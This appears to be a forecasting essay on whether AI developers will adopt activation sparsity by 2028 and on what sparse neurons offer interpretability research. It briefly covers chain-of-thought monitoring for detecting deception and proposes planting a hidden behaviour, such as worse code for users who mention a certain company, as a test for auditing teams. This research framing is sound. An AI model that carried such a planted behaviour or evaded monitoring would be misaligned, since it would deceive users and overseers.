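These probabilities are this reference's own judgement. The ranges show how much a reasonable person could move the number without new evidence.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Probability | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) A company serves a leading model with 2:4 activation sparsity | 60–75% | Independent tests on Rubin showing no loss on reasoning tasks | Serving programs that leave the feature out |
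| (A) The same, with public confirmation | 35–55% | A cloud provider listing it as an option | Another year of Rubin results without it |
| (A) The same, confirmed for feed-forward layers | 15–25% | Good accuracy on long reasoning with sparse neurons | Losses like those Qin measured |
| (B) Widely used on-device model with 90% sparsity in some layers | 20–35% | Sparse kernels in the standard phone software | Another Gemma generation without sparsity |
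| (C) Documented flagship with 90% neuron sparsity | 10–20% | NVIDIA publishing activation counts for Nemotron | NVIDIA replacing squared ReLU |
| (C) The same, through a deliberate target or penalty | 3–7% | A sparse model with over 100 billion parameters that matches a dense one | Poor results above 10 billion parameters |
| (D) Flagship made sparse partly for interpretability | 1–3% | A mid-sized commercial model released on those grounds | Good tools for reading dense models |

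The estimate for serving with 2:4 sparsity is high because the necessary hardware is already reaching AI developers and cloud providers. In July 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported that a Rubin rack was running OpenAI workloads. The same month, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业* (郑, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and that the French developer Mistral was deploying thousands of Rubin GPUs. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the platform in NVIDIA's March announcement, though neither mentioned sparsity.

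Only one of these companies, or one cloud provider serving an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, needs to leave the setting on for paying customers. Cloud providers that offer the same open-weight model compete mostly on price and speed, so they have the strongest reason to try it. The main reasons to keep the estimate below 75% are that the setting is off by default and that 2:4 weights have a poor six-year record.

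Developers are more likely to adopt activation sparsity in attention than in the feed-forward layers, where sparse inputs did far more damage in Qin's tests. An operator could leave the most sensitive layers dense, but this quickly reduces the speedup. With 2:4 weights, Qin found that making the safest half of the linear-layer arithmetic sparse gave a speedup of only 1.14 to 1.25 times. The estimate is therefore much lower for feed-forward layers, the only version that involves neurons.

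For on-device models, one developer has already adopted activation sparsity once, and several developers could each release two or three more generations of small models in two years. The technical case is reasonable. In a preliminary test of feed-forward layers alone, NimbleEdge ran them up to five times as fast on a CPU by using sparse kernels and caching the weights of recently active neurons. Developers also don't have to train a new model from scratch. PyTorch's post describes a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that regained about 60% sparsity after 15 billion tokens of further training with ReLU and lost about 1% in accuracy. It also describes later work that reached 80% to 90% sparsity.

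However, Google, which has the most experience with sparse on-device models, appears to have given them up, and the likely reasons still hold. A probability above a third would be justified only if there were some sign that Google or another large developer intended to try again.

The estimate for a documented flagship depends mostly on NVIDIA, which may already have built a flagship that is sparse enough. Nemotron 3 Ultra almost certainly uses squared ReLU, which left over 90% of activations at zero in the older Nemotron-H-8B. Ultra's experts could be less sparse, because the router picks experts that suit each token, so more of their neurons may be useful. Zhu and colleagues describe sparsity of 50% to 85% as typical of the models they set out to help. If Ultra or its successor exceeds 90%, NVIDIA would only have to count the zeros and publish the figure, though it has had little reason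 to do so.

A flagship with deliberately sparse neurons is a much bigger step. To get there from Cetin and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model by the end of 2028, a developer would have to repeat the result at perhaps 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, find that the models can still do hard reasoning, write kernels that work with MoE and 4-bit numbers, and start the main training run by early 2028. Each step could succeed, but there is little time for setbacks.

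Interpretability is the least likely reason for a flagship to become sparse, although developers do fund interpretability research. OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most connections are zero and the activations are sparse too. But the training procedure "optimize[s] for interpretability, not for hardware efficiency", and the paper concludes that such models can't catch up with dense ones in kernel efficiency. A company that served its flagship this way would pay more for every token. The remaining 1% to 3% probability mostly covers a developer that adopts sparsity for speed and mentions interpretability as an extra benefit. That would satisfy the definition without showing that interpretability had influenced the decision.

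### What secrecy hides

Anyone can check an open-weight model for sparse neurons by downloading it, feeding it text and counting the zeros, and a top-k target usually appears in the configuration file. For closed flagships, outsiders depend on the developer to disclose this information. OpenAI withheld the architecture, size and training hardware of GPT-4 in its 2023 technical report, and a developer that found a cheaper way to run its models would have a commercial reason not to disclose it. The two outcomes that concern flagships require a public statement from the developer, so a closed model could have very sparse neurons in 2028 without either outcome occurring.

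Serving with 2:4 sparsity is harder to check, even when the weights are public, because the server applies it without changing the model that people download. A researcher could send the same prompts to a paid service running an open-weight model and to a dense copy of that model, then compare the predicted probabilities. A difference would show that the service had changed something, but quantization or a different kernel could also cause it. The first two estimates in the table differ by about 20 percentage points to allow for companies that use 2:4 sparsity and never say so.

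The most useful public signs are therefore in software and benchmarks. Adoption would look more likely if vLLM, which removed support for 2:4 sparse weights, added support for Rubin's activation sparsity, or if any serving program turned it on by default. NVIDIA says that vLLM, SGLang and its own TensorRT-LLM already support its 4-bit format, which shows how quickly these programs adopt a feature that users want.

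Evidence of adoption could also come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark with accuracy requirements. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published results for Rubin on MLPerf Endpoints, MLPerf's new test of AI services. An entry that documents sparse activations and meets an accuracy requirement on a reasoning model would be better evidence than NVIDIA's own slides. Evidence of sparse neurons could appear in the activation function listed in each new Nemotron report and in the configuration file of the next small Gemma model.

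## Should interpretability researchers rely on efficiency pressure?

Interpretability researchers shouldn't rely on efficiency pressure. The kinds of sparsity that save developers money mostly don't seem to make neurons easier to interpret, and developers drop them when the savings shrink. Researchers can instead study ordinary models as they are, build sparse models for research, or ask developers to give up some efficiency for a more interpretable design. The best mix is probably to do most of the work on ordinary models, keep building sparse research models, and ask developers for one well-specified experiment before asking for a sparse flagship model.

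### Waiting for efficiency

Waiting for efficiency pressure is attractive because researchers wouldn't have to persuade anyone. If sparse neurons made models much cheaper to run, developers would adopt them anyway, and even companies with no interest in interpretability might end up with readable neurons. But no prominent researcher seems to defend waiting as a strategy. Li and colleagues, who linked natural sparsity to interpretability in 2022, didn't advise anyone to wait for it.

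The chance that a developer documents a flagship model with deliberately sparse neurons by the end of 2028 is perhaps 3–7%, so a research group that waited for such a model would lose time and probably have nothing to study.

Even if a developer released a model with sparse neurons, its later models might not keep them. Suppose sparse neurons cut a flagship model's running costs by 10%, and researchers spend two years building tools that depend on them. The developer's next chips multiply dense 4-bit numbers faster, and the saving falls to 2%. Because sparse neurons also make the model's predictions slightly worse, the developer goes back to dense ones, and the tools stop working even though nobody made a decision about interpretability. Something similar has already happened to ReLU's natural zeros, the sparse layers in Gemma 3n and vLLM's support for 2:4 weights.

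Readable chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, is the best precedent for a by-product that developers decided to protect. It arose from training models to solve hard problems. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it as already informative about behaviour such as deception, but calls full reliance on it "a brittle strategy". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" in its subtitle. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) then proposed two scores for developers to track: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything needed to reach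 the answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that an extra training stage recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded chains of thought. A by-product can therefore become a goal, but the value of chain of thought was obvious early on because people can read it without special tools, and there is no comparable demonstration for the sparse neurons of any commercial model. Chain of thought also makes models better at hard problems, which gives developers a reason besides safety to keep it, whereas sparse neurons tend to make predictions slightly worse and save little in return.

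### Studying ordinary models as they are

Leading models will probably keep dense neurons for years, and researchers can't wait for a sparse successor to address a safety problem in one of them. Those who take this view can point to the small neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama. Their method needs no extra training. It also works without matched pairs of sentences, which researchers often won't have for behaviour outside a benchmark. Because it uses the model's own neurons, they can apply it to every version of a model saved during training, whereas sparse autoencoders would need extra computation each time.

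Other methods re-express a finished model without training a second network. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W with the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

`W ≈ A B`

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. Suppose a column of A has 2 in position 3, −1 in position 40 and zeros elsewhere, and the matching row of B is non-zero only in positions 7 and 12. For an input x, the unit computes 2x₃ − x₄₀ and adds multiples of the result to entries 7 and 12 of the output. A researcher can switch the unit off and see how the model's answer changes. The product AB can't match W exactly, so Yan and colleagues choose A and B to minimise the error on a sample of the model's real activations, which makes the approximation most accurate on the kinds of input W actually receives.

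They replaced one feed-forward matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small, in three Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. Their method was as faithful to the original model as a transcoder while using less than 1% as much data, and the resulting circuits generally had fewer connections. They also replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, but the errors accumulated and they had to fine-tune the remaining non-zero values. They tested only one matrix in the largest model, and the tasks were simple, such as choosing the right pronoun. A unit with few connections also doesn't necessarily represent anything recognisable.

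Some researchers instead try to describe a model's internal states in words, which doesn't require the model to be sparse. Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations, meaning internal states that a model can put into words, is one example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several related methods, including LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words.

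The main objection is that better tools can't help if the model's computation is too complicated. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* that training doesn't reward simple solutions, so even an accurate description of a model may be impossible to understand. They illustrate this with a tiny model that adds two-digit numbers. Although the task has a simple solution, the model's attention layers spread information about each token across all positions.

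Their remedy is to simplify a model that has already been trained. They add a gate between each pair of tokens that lets information through or blocks it, then train the model to keep as few gates open as possible while keeping prediction error within a chosen limit. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of attention connections stayed active. Across the two models they tested, the circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The method addresses a gap in the Sparse Transformer, which has sparse neurons but dense attention.

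Draye and colleagues describe the method as preserving performance, but they allowed OLMo's prediction error to rise from 2.25 to as much as 2.29, which corresponds to about 4% higher perplexity. They also used sequences of only 512 tokens, so it is unclear how many connections a model would need for a long document.

If a developer serves a simplified model to users, an explanation of its circuits describes the model they are using. Otherwise, researchers still have to check that the original model works the same way. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly counts interpretable components as built in only if they lie on the path that computes the output. Sparse neurons and Draye's gates meet this standard, but a separately trained sparse autoencoder doesn't.

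How much this matters depends on researchers' goals. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Researchers can often detect one known behaviour in an ordinary model, but they have more reason to start with a model that is easier to understand if they want a complete account.

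### Sparse models as research instruments

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI designed language models to be interpretable, without trying to make them fast. They forced most of the weights to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes it hard for a neuron to share a feature with hundreds of others, and it lets a researcher trace where the neuron's input comes from.

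After each training step, the team kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

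For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it when the rest of the model's activations were fixed at their averages. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a comparable prediction error. When the researchers removed these circuits and left the rest of the model running, performance on the tasks dropped sharply.

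The circuit for closing strings is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. Each of the three circuits that the team studied by hand took a researcher about a day, and the other two were harder to explain.

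One of these results also revealed a weakness in ordinary dense models. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

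### Why OpenAI's models won't become products

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. A GPU's tensor cores handle scattered non-zero weights as poorly as they handle scattered active neurons. An H100 does about 989 trillion half-precision operations per second on those cores and only about 60 trillion on its other units. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters.

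Gao and his coauthors conclude that using the method to train frontier models would be infeasible. In a summary on the AI Alignment Forum, Gao writes that the main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. In a comment on that summary, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and his coauthors acknowledge in the paper that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

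Gao and colleagues' results also complicate the case for activation sparsity. They kept one activation in four (75% sparsity) and found that a little activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between ability and interpretability. The Sparse Transformer, by contrast, had very readable neurons at 99.9% sparsity. A possible explanation, for which Gao and colleagues report some evidence, is that sparse weights already push neurons to specialise, so more of them can be active without making the model harder to interpret. If so, much of the interpretability in their models comes from weight sparsity, which developers have no commercial reason to adopt.

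### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

The OpenAI team sees two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. Researchers could find sparse circuits in existing dense models, or they could develop more efficient ways to train models for interpretability, which the team says "might be easier to put in production".

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators called bridges between them. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts the sparse model's into the dense model's. Training penalises poor translations, including those that lead to a different prediction when one model takes over from the other partway through.

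To test the bridges between the sparse and dense models, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

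Bridges could be useful for safety even if they explain only part of a model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves a behaviour such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. That would take far less computation than covering everything a frontier model can do, and developers wouldn't have to change the models they serve.

### What later studies found

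The circuits need more scrutiny. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was mixed. But Drori also found that the pruning method could produce circuits for things the model doesn't do. In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units, compared with about 10 for a real task on pronouns, did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy.

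Pruning could also find the wrong explanation for a real ability. For example, "When Rita was at the store, Leo urged" should continue with "her". If the two names differ in gender in every example, a circuit can get the right answer by choosing the opposite of Leo's gender. Drori pruned a model on such examples, then tested it with two names of the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on this test, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

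Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The circuits in these tests may also be less faithful than OpenAI's, because Drori set unused activations to zero instead of freezing them at their averages. A commenter on the post suspects, but hadn't checked, that recent work on ordinary neurons has a similar problem, because researchers who remove many units at once can end up with a set whose errors cancel out. This may be less of a problem for Arora and colleagues, because they rank neurons by estimated effect instead of searching for the set with the best final score.

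Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. For example, one weight matters near words such as "called" and "shouted". A weight passes if its rule accounts for at least 75% of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of the text. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

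| Model | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports that 17–35% of weights are interpretable in sparse models and 5–9% in dense ones, which matches the results of the easier test. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. On the stricter test, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the dense model's. Even so, the method couldn't reliably explain about 90% of the sparse model's non-zero weights.

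Sparse models can also help researchers choose tools for ordinary models, because their neurons provide a known right answer to check the tools against. In the Sparse Transformer, the transcoder's advantage over the sparse autoencoder held when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active units and tried two newer training methods. They also released checkpoints from every tenth of training, so others can study how readable neurons form.

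### Asking developers to accept a cost

Developers pay for other safety measures, so in principle they could pay for readable neurons even if these don't save money. The practical question is how the cost changes with scale. Suppose that, in a small experiment, an interpretable model needs 10% more training computation than an ordinary one. If the overhead stays at 10%, a $100 million training run would cost $110 million. If it doubles with every tenfold increase in computation, it would reach 80% in a run a thousand times larger than the experiment.

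*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that building in an interpretable structure caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computation, and concludes that an interpretable model of frontier quality is feasible. This is the best evidence for asking developers to accept some loss of efficiency, but the design tested used a bottleneck built around concepts instead of sparse neurons. The closest result for sparse activations comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that the gap in quality between sparse and dense models narrowed as models grew but widened with greater sparsity.

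The benefit is harder to establish than the drawback. Barez and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. A developer could reasonably object to making its flagship model worse for the sake of a method that hasn't yet been shown to be useful. Researchers would therefore do better to ask for a four-part experiment first.

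1. An activation function with exact zeros. The developer uses ReLU or a top-k rule in place of SiLU from the start of training.
2. A sparsity target for each feed-forward layer, such as 99%. An average across layers could hide several dense ones. The developer should also report dead neurons, because they raise the sparsity figure without making the model more readable. In Korznikov and colleagues' widest and sparsest model, 22.9% of the neurons were dead.
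3. An interpretability score next to the prediction error. The test should include near misses. For a neuron that seems to respond to loud sounds, for example, some of the passages should describe quiet ones.
4. A matched ablation at scale, meaning a comparison of two models that differ only in sparsity. The developer trains both on the same data at two or more sizes, up to at least 10 billion parameters, and releases the weights.

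The experiment would be small for a leading developer. Training two 10-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each would take about 0.3% as much computation as training a flagship that uses 49 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens. Training them ten times longer would raise this to about 3%, but it would be worthwhile because short runs may make sparse models look better than they are. Training another pair of models, this time MoEs, would show whether the result holds for the design that most leading open-weight models use.

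### What would justify a sparse flagship?

The results would have to show that quality loss stays small as models grow, including on long reasoning tasks. The sparse model would also have to be easier to understand than its dense counterpart when researchers use the best available tools on both. Comparing only the raw neurons would understate how well researchers can understand the dense model, which they can already study with transcoders or sparse weight decomposition.

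A practical test would be more convincing than any interpretability score. The developer could train the same hidden behaviour into both models, such as giving worse code to users who mention a particular company, and ask independent teams to find it. If the teams working on the sparse model succeeded more often or much faster, developers would have a clear reason to accept some loss of quality. If they did no better, researchers should stop asking for sparse flagship models and use sparse models only as research tools.

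It is unclear how much performance developers would give up to make their models easier to interpret. No developer is known to have released a flagship model that performs measurably worse in exchange for more readable internals. The nearest comparison is with existing practices, mentioned by Anwar and colleagues, that protect a model's chain of thought from direct training pressure. A developer that follows them gives up a training signal that might have improved the model in other ways, but the size of any resulting performance loss isn't public.

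Developers accept small losses for efficiency, as NVIDIA did with 4-bit training. Sparse neurons raised prediction error by a similar amount, about 1% to 2.5%, in experiments by Lomeli and colleagues and by Cetin and colleagues. If the practical test succeeded, researchers might therefore realistically ask developers to accept an increase of about 1%, but a model that needed several times as much computation would have little chance of adoption.

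NVIDIA is the natural developer to approach first, because it already trains models with squared ReLU and releases their weights. It would only need to add a sparsity penalty or a top-k rule to one of two otherwise identical models. Researchers can strengthen that request by scoring the neurons of existing Nemotron models, which they can do without NVIDIA's help.
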